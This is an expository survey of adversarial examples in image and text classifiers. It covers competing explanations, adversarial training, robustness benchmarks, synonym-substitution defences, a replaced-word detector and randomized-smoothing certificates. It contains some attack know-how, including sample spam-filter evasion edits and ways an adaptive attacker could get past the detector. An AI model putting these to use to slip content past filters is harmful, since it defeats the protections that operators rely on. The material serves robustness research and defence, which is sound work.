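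Nakkiran's reply to Ilyas and colleagues shows that non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. He constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between models. A network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images, so they contain no generally useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist. Their experiments show that non-robust features are enough to produce adversarial examples, but not how many arise this way.

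*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns should be called features. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. This is a stricter standard than helping a classifier predict the labels of one dataset.

### High-dimensional geometry

According to other arguments, adversarial examples are mathematically unavoidable for every classifier, however it was trained. These arguments rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. If a set fills half of such a space, almost every point outside the set is close to it.

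The space of images with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a cube with n dimensions. For any set that fills at least half of this cube, the share of the cube farther than ε from the set, in the ℓ2 norm, is at most

exp(−πε²)

At ε = 1 this is 4.3% for any n. In a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1, if spread evenly, shifts each colour value by only two-thirds of a brightness level.

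Now suppose that a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to each class, and that the images of each class are spread fairly evenly over the cube. The region outside "dog" then fills more than half of the cube, so almost every image of a dog lies close to an image with another label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, give the bound that Shafahi and colleagues derived from this reasoning. A random image from a class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

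1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1 and the bound at ε = 1 is 99.3%. If it is spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube, U is 1,000, but ε = 2 is enough to raise the bound to 99.97%.

The bound applies even to a classifier that labels every unaltered image correctly. Other groups had already proved similar results for data on concentric spheres, for images generated smoothly from random numbers, and for imperfect classifiers on any sufficiently concentrated data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the bound to targeted attacks. If each of 1,000 classes fills a thousandth of the cube, the extra ℓ2 distance needed to reach a chosen class is about 1.5, however many pixels the image has.

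This explanation depends on how widely the images of a class are spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested its assumption about that spread on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images. For each class, they fitted the smallest box around its images, with the sides aligned to the directions in which the images varied most. They expressed the box's volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values in an image. At 32 × 32 pixels, n is 3,072. The average λ for the seed classes was 0.80, which corresponds to a typical side length of 0.45 and a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube of all possible images.

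U must then be at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷, and the bound falls below zero for any realistic change. The bound is informative only when the typical change per pixel value reaches about half the full brightness range. At 96 × 96 pixels, λ rose to 2.91, so the classes occupied an even smaller share of a larger space.

These volumes are rough estimates. Each seed class had only 300 photographs, which the researchers expanded to at least 30,000 with flips, crops and filters. At 96 × 96 pixels, that is barely more images than dimensions, which can make the boxes look thinner than the classes are. But λ would have to be almost zero for the bound to be useful, and the estimates are far above that.

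The finding removes a proof that robust classifiers are impossible, but it doesn't prove that they are possible. Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies an exponentially small volume. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier is guaranteed to exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who cite this result, think this separation is generally impossible to check for real images.

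Yet higher resolution did make images easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions. On the food photographs, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every size. The table gives the smallest limit on the change that let the attack succeed on 90% of images:

| Resolution | Typical change per pixel value, in brightness levels | ℓ2 norm of the whole change |
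|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 400 × 400 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

The change per pixel value fell by more than half, but the total length of the change (its ℓ2 norm) rose. Higher resolution therefore makes attacks harder to see, even though the decision boundary is farther away by that measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the data's geometry or the networks' design.

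A theorem about untrained networks suggests that adversarial examples may arise without any training data. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that, in a two-class convolutional network with random weights, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the label of a given input with a probability of at least 95%. If most of the input's n values are not close to zero, this step is shorter than the input by a factor of the order of √n, which is essentially the smallest change that could work.

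Their proof has a simpler version, in which the attacker follows the gradient continuously. It combines three facts, each true with high probability:

- The output for the original input lies between −a and a, where a is a constant, and its sign gives the label.
- The gradient at that input has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays above 2C/3 along the whole path. Moving a distance of 2a/C along the gradient changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than enough to cross zero. The third fact is a form of near-linearity, so for random networks, Goodfellow and colleagues' premise follows from the theorem.

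The result for random networks requires a fixed number of layers, layers that don't widen much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. Its larger limitation is that it doesn't cover trained networks. An untrained network's labels mean nothing, and training might remove the sensitivity to small input changes or make it worse.

### Too large a set of accepted images

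Salvatore and colleagues return to trained networks and ask which images a network would confidently accept as, say, a cat. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

all images x in [0, 1]ᴰ with p(cat | x) > 0.9

where D is the number of pixel values. They argue that the set spreads in almost every direction through the space of images, that a set so widely spread lies close to every point, and that any photograph of a dog is therefore a short step from something the network would call a cat.

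To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%. They then measured how many directions the samples spread in, using the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. The ratio is D if the samples vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary in only one.

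The set of images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network (94.78% accuracy) assigns to a class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. Natural photographs of a single class had about 10, or about 20 by a second method based on the distances between neighbouring samples. On ImageNet, the set for a standard ResNet-50 had over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's sets for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters both had more than 135,000. Most of the sampled images looked like static to a person, as do some of the "fooling images" of Nguyen and colleagues.

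A toy calculation connects dimension with distance. If the accepted set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions at a random place in the cube, the average squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and each of them adds 1/6. The second applies if the image is also too far out in the remaining directions. For CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance is about 509 at d = 20, as long as R is at least 1.8. Two random images are 512 apart on the same scale, so a set with few dimensions is hardly closer than a single random image.

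For an ellipsoid that spans all 3,072 dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 50. With the radii they used, the formula gives about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Both figures are far below 512 but still too large to explain an attack, because a change of 8 brightness levels in every value has a squared ℓ2 norm of only 3.

The test on real networks is therefore more important. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. More robust networks had accepted sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay farther from those sets. Even the most robust networks still had a participation ratio, a measure of the effective number of dimensions, of about 250. In one of these networks, some samples became recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer when the ratio for their class fell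 to between 80 and 140.

This correlation doesn't show that fewer dimensions cause robustness. Adversarial training could produce both, and the study didn't test whether reducing the dimension directly makes a network more robust. The 90% confidence threshold also affects the two kinds of network differently. Ordinary networks often have at least 95% confidence in their correct answers, while robust ones have about 60% to 70%. For a robust network, the threshold therefore excludes many ordinary photographs and selects an unusually extreme set.

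The two measurements are also linked, because a short distance automatically produces a high participation ratio. If the accepted set is close to every random starting image, the search stops almost where it began, and the samples keep nearly all the variety of the original noise. The two correlations are therefore not independent confirmations.

The comparison with people is even less exact, because Salvatore and colleagues measured only the photographs in a dataset. People also recognise dogs in drawings and through faint static, which can vary in every direction. People don't see cats in random noise, so the gap is probably real, but it may be smaller than the gap between 3,060 and 20.

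### Features packed into too few dimensions

Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it can give separate, perpendicular directions. A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 directions at right angles to each other, so if it needs to represent 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. This works well as long as only a few features are active at once.

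Overlap causes interference. When a network reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the true strength of feature j, each v is a feature's direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 per feature, but 0.5 in total. An attacker can thus make the network detect something that is absent by slightly activating many unrelated features. This is the linear argument again, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

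Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They varied how often the features occurred, because networks pack rarer features more tightly. Vulnerability rose with the amount of superposition, except for a dip when the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as adversarially trained ones.

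The evidence from real networks is only indirect. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis estimated the active features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into many features. PGD examples activated 351 features in the last group of layers, compared with 126 for unaltered images. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which suggests that robust networks have less superposition. But Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether it caused the vulnerability there.

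Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a classification task in which the correct answer is still known after any change to the input. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. An attack counts only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class.

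With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the best perturbation calculated from the network's weights. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.92, and random perturbations had a similarity of zero. This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition's role than it looks, because the best perturbation in a linear network always follows the gradient, and PGD should find it with or without superposition.

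The rate at which adversarial examples transferred between two networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues also inserted narrow layers into image classifiers and found the pattern of perturbations they had predicted. They claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

### From pixels to words

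Most of this evidence comes from images or synthetic numerical data. Synonym substitution attacks differ because the attacker can change only a limited number of words, and each change is discrete.

The linear argument applies only partly to text. Word scores can add up, as in the toy film review, and a gradient can estimate which replacement will hurt the model's prediction most. But a short sentence has too few words for thousands of tiny changes to add up. When replacing "film" with "films" alone reverses BERT's answer, the cause is the model's large response to that single change.

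The non-robust features explanation applies more naturally to text. The definition by Ilyas and colleagues works with any set of allowed changes, so synonym sets can replace the ε-ball. A word can predict the label in the training data even when its synonym does not. The spam filters of 2004 relied on counts of such words. A direct test would repeat the mislabelled-data experiment with altered reviews, but the synonyms would have to preserve the meaning, because otherwise the new labels might be correct.

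Concentration of measure also applies to sequences of independently chosen words, where distance is the number of words changed. The number of changes needed to cause an error then grows roughly with the square root of the text's length. But the words in real sentences are strongly dependent on each other, and the theorem allows any replacement, including ones that change the meaning, so it is of little use for explaining attacks restricted to synonyms.

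Salvatore and colleagues offer only a conjecture about language. They expect that for any next word, a huge number of gibberish texts would lead a language model to predict it. This could explain attacks that use nonsense strings, but not necessarily those that use natural-sounding paraphrases.

Superposition is the easiest of the model-based explanations to extend to language models, because a language model turns words into continuous vectors in its first layer. As Stevinson and colleagues note, Llama 3 8B selects from more than 128,000 tokens using a vector with 4,096 dimensions, so its output directions must overlap. Neither Stevinson and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis tested whether synonym attacks exploit this overlap.

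### One fact or several

Some of these explanations describe the same thing at different levels, so more than one can be true of the same classifier. In the two-measurement example, the faint measurement is a non-robust feature that helps predict the label, and training gives it a weight of 40. Because the score is linear, a small shift in the faint measurement can then outweigh the large measurement. An input with a large measurement of −1 and a faint one of +0.1 gets the label +1 with 99.8% confidence, even though its large measurement is typical of the other class. The set of confidently accepted inputs is also oversized, because it includes everything on one side of a straight line and so extends without limit into regions that contain no data.

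Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect non-robust features with superposition. He gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood for robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested, which left fewer features to pack together. The result shows that adversarial training can possibly reduce superposition by removing non-robust features, but the setup made this outcome likely because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so dropping a weak one hurt performance very little.

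The explanations differ on what a perturbation contains. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the change that makes a model label a dog as a cat carries a pattern also found in real photographs of cats. Under superposition, the change may instead activate many features unrelated to cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful features, which can also account for the mislabelled-data experiment. Nakkiran's examples are harder to reconcile with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because a network learns nothing useful from them.

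The proposed explanations also differ in what they imply could remove adversarial examples. If non-robust features were the only cause, removing them from the training data would be enough, and the companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that this helps. But Daniely and Mehalel's random networks are vulnerable even before training, which suggests that the network itself is also a cause. If superposition is a main cause, Gorton and Lewis expect a robust network to represent fewer features, because its features could not overlap. Only the concentration theorems would rule out every remedy, and they rely on an assumption that natural images appear to violate.

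## Training models to resist, and measuring whether they do

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks on its current parameters, is one of the most popular defences for both images and text. Goodfellow and colleagues used the single-step FGSM for these attacks. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues replaced it with PGD and formulated the training goal in a way researchers still use.

### A minimum over a maximum

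Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The attacker controls the inner maximum and may choose a different change δ for every image. The trainer controls the outer minimum and has to find one set of parameters for all of them. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD provides an approximation. One training step works like this:

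1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run PGD on each image to find an altered copy with a high loss.
3. Hold the altered copies fixed and adjust the parameters slightly to lower the loss on them.
4. Discard the altered copies and take a new batch, because the adjusted model has different weaknesses.

Some researchers train on the original images as well as the altered copies. Durgule weighted the losses on the two sets equally, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done with FGSM.

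The method needs a lot of computation because one PGD step takes about as much as one ordinary training step. Both send the image forwards through the network and the gradient backwards. Durgule's 20 PGD steps, followed by an update on both versions of each image, take roughly 22 times as much computation as ordinary training. Trainers use fewer steps on larger datasets. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) studied four ImageNet classifiers whose developers had used three PGD steps, which takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. For three of the four classifiers, training went through the 1.3 million photographs 300 times, so each needed about 1.6 billion forward and backward passes.

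Adversarial training can also lower clean accuracy. In the classifier with two measurements from the previous section, an attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 can reverse which class the faint one indicates. Adversarial training therefore reduces its weight to zero, and clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to 84.1%.

The loss in clean accuracy depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can shift each measurement by only 0.05, the faint measurement still indicates the right class after the attack. The best classifier then gives it about half its former weight, and clean accuracy is 98.4%. Real images contain many patterns of different strengths, and a larger budget makes more of them unusable.

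### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. If an attack fails to find a change that fools the model when one exists, the image is wrongly counted as robust. The measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true value on the same images, but never lower.

Some defences widen this gap by leaving the attack without a usable gradient. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how to circumvent such defences in "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security". The models had looked robust because the attacks failed to find their weaknesses.

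This can easily happen with the linear photograph model from earlier. Multiplying its weights and constant by 100 changes no label, but raises the photograph's score from +2 to +200. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is now about 10⁻⁸⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The model appears robust, but changing each input by one brightness level still changes its label. An attacker can recover the gradient by dividing the logits by 100. Defensive distillation also made the logits very large, and Carlini and Wagner defeated it with a loss based on logits.

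Rounding the pixel values can hide the gradient too, because a tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested a simple version of this defence on an MNIST network. PGD with ε = 0.15 had reduced the network's accuracy from 98.6% to 32.5%, and rounding the attacked images to 16 brightness levels raised it to 46.6%.

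But they computed the attack against the network without the rounding. An attacker who knew about the defence could plan for it, since the 16 levels are 0.067 apart and a budget of 0.15 can move a pixel by two levels. Accuracy against that attacker might be well below 46.6%. Hummel and colleagues present the defence only as an illustration and warn against treating it as strong protection.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

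Researchers can also overestimate robustness by accident, for example by choosing a poor step size for PGD. In 2020, Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove such choices. It runs several complementary attacks that have no settings to adjust, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all of them fail. According to Durgule, many models that had seemed reliable did much worse on this stricter test.

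RobustBench, the public ranking, orders models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For ImageNet, the ranking uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the 8/255 that is common for CIFAR-10. Reznik and colleagues give these scores for their four classifiers:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
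| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Scores under AutoAttack were only 1.6 to 4.3 points lower than under PGD, so there is no sign that these models' robustness comes from hidden gradients. Even the best of them misclassified more than a third of the photographs when each pixel value could change by up to 4 brightness levels. The scores come from a sample of 1,000 photographs, so the margin of error is about 3 points either way. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were on RobustBench when Reznik and colleagues consulted it in February 2025, but newer models may have overtaken them since.

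AutoAttack's results are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. Because the suite is the same for every model, it can miss a weakness that an attack designed for a particular defence would find. Only a proof could show that no allowed change fools the model, as the next section explains.

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

A robustness score covers only images within a small distance of a photograph. Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust classifiers also classify images outside that range as people do.

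Ordinary photographs are a weak test of whether a classifier judges images as people do. Good classifiers give most of them the same labels people do, even if their decision boundaries are very different from people's. But if two classifiers label an image differently, at least one of them must disagree with any given person. Images optimised to make classifiers disagree therefore expose differences from human judgement that ordinary photographs would rarely reveal.

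In earlier work, Golan and colleagues had searched for such images by changing pixels directly. When both classifiers were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the results. Reznik and colleagues instead used BigGAN, a network that generates images from 128 random numbers and a choice of class. They assigned a different target class to each of two classifiers, A to one and B to the other, and searched for inputs to BigGAN that minimised

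−log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to their targets. If both are 90%, the loss is 0.2. If one is 99% and the other 1%, it is 4.6, so the search can't succeed by convincing only one classifier. It was an evolutionary search that compared 22 candidates in each generation and used only the classifiers' probabilities, so hidden gradients could not obstruct it.

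The targets came from eight ImageNet classes, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. Six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination gave 1,008 images. Sixty people judged 168 images each, so every image had ten judgements. With no time limit, they chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

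| Prediction of a participant's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images built to target it | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same, where all ten participants agreed | 45.3–54.5% |
| The same, where the participant was certain | 48.0–52.6% |
| Majority of the other participants, on the targeted images | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same four classifiers, on images built to target other models | 64.6–72.0% |
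| 17 other robust classifiers, on all the images | 60.7–73.2% |

The targeted classifiers did no better than the 50% expected from random guessing, even on images that all ten people had labelled the same way.

Part of this result follows from the design, because the two targeted classifiers always disagreed. Exactly one of them matched each participant's choice, so the average across the four had to be about 50%. But any single classifier could have scored much higher. Reznik and colleagues simulated cases where one classifier's probabilities matched those of people, and found that this classifier agreed with people on 85.5% to 87.9% of choices. No real classifier scored much higher than the rest, so none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others.

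The untargeted models give a better measure of the gap, because nothing in the design fixed their average. These 17 additional classifiers, all from RobustBench, matched an individual participant on 67.3% of choices on average, whereas two participants matched each other on 81.3%. The models agreed with one another no more often than with people, at 67.2%, so their errors on these images partly differed from model to model. Neither a model's robustness, measured by its accuracy under PGD, nor its number of parameters correlated significantly with its agreement with people.

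When Reznik and colleagues took confidence into account, they found a weak correspondence between people and the two convolutional networks. On a scale from −1 to 1, ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15.

These results are compatible with the robustness scores, because the generated images could lie far from any photograph, where adversarial training provides no direct guidance. Some images also looked ambiguous, and participants could not answer "neither", but they agreed with each other too often to have been guessing. Salvatore and colleagues similarly found that robust networks still assign far too varied a set of images to a given class.

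### Training text classifiers on altered words and vectors

A text classifier can train on adversarial texts, but new ones are slow to produce. In tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, TextFooler needed about 317 queries to BERT per news item. At that rate, attacking each of the 120,000 training items in AG's News once would take about 38 million queries, and the trainer would have to repeat the attacks as the model's parameters changed.

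Researchers often generate a limited number of adversarial texts and add them to a model's training data. Wang, Jin and colleagues did this with PWWS, a synonym-substitution attack, applying it to a tenth of the training texts and then retraining several models. On IMDB movie reviews, accuracy under PWWS rose from 4.4% to 5.3% for a convolutional network and from 40.7% to 52.2% for BERT. The researchers suspect that the method needs far more adversarial texts than current attacks can generate.

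Trainers can also perturb the word vectors instead of the words. They solve the same min-max problem as for images, except that they add δ to the word vectors. The model can learn from perturbed vectors even though they seldom match real words, and computing them is much faster than searching for replacement words.

Li, Xu and colleagues compared these methods on BERT. FreeLB is an existing method that perturbs word vectors, and FreeLB++ is their own version of it:

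| Training method | AG's News, clean | AG's News, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| PGD on word vectors | 94.7% | 24.8% | 93.2% | 26.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

FreeLB++ takes more steps and removes the limit on the length of the perturbation δ, which can then be as long as the number of steps times the step size. Li, Xu and colleagues think the usual limit, often 0.01, exposes the model to too few variations. Models resisted attacks best when trained with about 30 steps, and accuracy fell with more.

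The methods that perturb vectors slightly raised clean accuracy, so the trade-off in the two-measurement example isn't universal. FreeLB++ was not the best defence against every attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG's News, its accuracy was 41.8%, compared with 42.9% for BERT trained with added adversarial texts.

### Making synonyms look the same to the model

Synonym encoding, the defence that Wang, Jin and colleagues designed, replaces every word with a code before the classifier reads the text. If "film" and "movie" share a code, swapping one for the other changes nothing in the input. The method assigns the codes as follows:

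1. Go through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent.
2. If a word has no code yet, look at its synonyms, meaning up to ten close neighbours among the counter-fitted word vectors.
3. If any of them already has a code, give the word the code of the closest one. Otherwise, make the word its own code.
4. Give the same code to all its synonyms that don't have one yet.

The classifier then trains on the encoded texts as usual. On IMDB, BERT's clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.5%, but its accuracy under the PWWS attack rose from 40.7% to 89.3%.

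A later test by an overlapping group of researchers gave a lower figure. In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) let the attack choose from up to eight neighbours of each word, whereas they say the original test allowed four. Accuracy under PWWS was 72.3% with synonym encoding and 16.6% without it. The extra candidates probably included more words whose code differed from the original word's.

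Such gaps are hard to avoid because a word can have several meanings. Yang and colleagues give the example of "substantial", which belongs to two groups of synonyms but can have only one code. An attacker can therefore replace it with a synonym that has a different code, which changes the classifier's input.

Their own method leaves the words distinct and adjusts their vectors during training. For each word, it adds this term to the usual loss:

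average distance to its synonyms − average distance to random words (each capped at α) + α

Minimising the term draws synonyms together and pushes unrelated words apart until they are α away. Without the push, chains of words with overlapping meanings would collapse into one another, and clean accuracy was lowest when Yang and colleagues set α to zero. After training, "substantial" was an average distance of 0.0004 from one group of synonyms, 3.85 from the other group, and 6.69 from a group of unrelated words.

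With this method, BERT classified 91.3% of clean IMDB reviews correctly, and 81.2% under the PWWS attack. One pass through the training data took 12 minutes, compared with 11 for ordinary training and 100 for a method that searches for harmful mixtures of synonym vectors.

These results depend on the defender knowing which synonyms the attacker will use. Yang and colleagues used the same synonym sets to train the model and to define allowed attacks. Li, Xu and colleagues tested three defences on AG's News against the TextFooler attack. Accuracy was 39.0% to 46.6% when attacker and defender shared synonym sets, but 28.2% to 31.8% when they used different word vectors to find synonyms. They recommend assuming that the attacker's list is unknown, since a defender can't control it.

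Treating neighbouring words as equivalent could also erase real differences in meaning. To test this, Wang, Jin and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in news items with arbitrary ones, and a convolutional network's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. This result is reassuring for sorting news by topic, but not for tasks such as entailment, where a single word can change the correct answer.

### Votes that hide the scores

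Text defences can also look strong because they deprive the attack of information. Some classify many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the answers. They can average the logits or let each copy vote for a label. Li, Xu and colleagues tried both versions of two such defences under TextFooler on AG's News:

| Defence | Average of logits | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms | 31.8% | 78.6% |
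| RanMASK, which hides 5% of the words | 21.5% | 68.6% |

If nearly all the copies vote the same way, a harmful replacement may not change the vote, and TextFooler, which relies on small changes in confidence, stops trying to replace that word. The underlying classifier is unchanged, so much of the apparent gain may disappear against an attack designed for votes. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend averaging logits when testing a defence. Both defences can also provide a form of proof, which doesn't depend on how well an attack searches.

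### Detecting replaced words

A detector leaves the classifier alone and tries to recognise altered texts. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, repurposed ELECTRA, a language model that learned to tell original words from substitutes proposed by another model. Their detector works in four steps:

1. ELECTRA estimates for each token how likely it is to be a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
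3. It asks the classifier for its confidence in the original prediction, with and without the masks.
4. If the confidence changes by more than about 0.3, it flags the text.

An attack on one news item replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", which changed the classifier's label from science and technology to world news. After the detector masked most of the altered words, the classifier returned to the original label with 96% confidence. Masking a few odd words in an unaltered text usually changes the prediction much less.

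Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on three collections of texts and four word-level attacks, including the stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered texts, the detector caught between 96.3% and 100% of the adversarial ones. Checking 2,444 news items took 35 seconds, compared with 9 for the classifier alone and 384 for a detector that deletes each word in turn.

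A false-alarm rate of 10% would be a serious problem where attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 incoming messages were adversarial, the detector would catch about 98 but also flag 9,990 harmless messages, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. With a higher threshold, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

None of the attacks in the test tried to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could run ELECTRA and reject replacements that look suspicious. The attacker could also keep replacing words after the label changes, so that masking five of them no longer restores the original prediction. The detector needs a version of ELECTRA for each language. Zhu and colleagues tested it only on replaced words, and a fluent rewrite by a language model may contain no word that looks out of place.

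### Why scores for images and text cannot be compared

Hummel and colleagues also tested a spam filter, so their study seems to offer a direct comparison between images and text. The digit network and the filter, a small version of BERT, were about equally accurate on unaltered inputs:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 98.63% | PGD, ε = 0.15 | 32.47% accuracy |
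| Digit classifier | 98.63% | PGD, ε = 0.30 | 0.41% accuracy |
| Spam filter | 98.75% | Fixed list of edits | No detected spam message in the examples shown got through |

The edits to the spam messages included changing "network customer" to "netw0rk cust0mer", adding spaces and ending with "Thanks for your time." In one case the edits helped the filter, which had missed the original message but classified it as spam with near certainty after some letters had changed.

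Hummel and colleagues' experiment can't support their conclusion that vulnerability depends strongly on the kind of input, because they optimised the pixel changes against the digit network but chose the text edits in advance. The closest image equivalent of text edits chosen in advance is random noise, which ordinary image classifiers also withstand well. BERT did far worse on film reviews when TextFooler searched for the most damaging words. Hummel and colleagues acknowledge that they left out automated search and looked at only a small set of messages.

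Robust accuracy scores for image and text classifiers can't be compared directly, even if both attacks are optimised, because no number of replaced words corresponds to a pixel budget of 0.15. A robust accuracy of 60% on ImageNet and one of 50% on AG's News measure resistance to different sets of changes, so the ten-point difference doesn't show that the image classifier is more robust.

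## Proving that no allowed change alters the answer

Attacks can only give an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof, for one model and one input, that no change within a stated set alters the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Robust accuracy for that set of changes lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest attack.

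### What a certificate guarantees

For a linear classifier, the decision boundary lies at a distance of |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₂ from the input, so no shorter change can alter the label. The photograph in the earlier worked example has a score of +2, and the classifier's 150,528 weights, each of size 0.01, have an ℓ2 norm of 3.9. This proves that the photograph's label is safe from every change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.51, including changes that no known attack would find.

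Deep networks have no such formula. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method always determines whether a harmful change exists, but by 2019 nobody had made one work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. A conservative method either proves that no harmful change exists or gives no answer, so an input without such a proof may still be safe. Szegedy and colleagues' inconclusive calculation for AlexNet was conservative.

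A certificate guarantees only that the allowed changes would leave the model's answer the same. For a new photograph whose label nobody has checked, that answer could still be wrong.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g that comes with certificates:

1. Add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
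2. Classify the noisy copy with f.
3. Repeat this many times and return the class that f chose most often.

Smoothing turns a network's resistance to random noise into a guarantee against adversarial changes. The guarantee covers only the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, so an adversarial example may still fool the network when no noise is added.

Suppose f gives the winning class to a share p of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change with an ℓ2 norm below

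R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.645 for p = 0.95. The formula assumes the worst case, in which a single rival class gets all the remaining votes. If the runner-up has a smaller share q, the radius is larger, at ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

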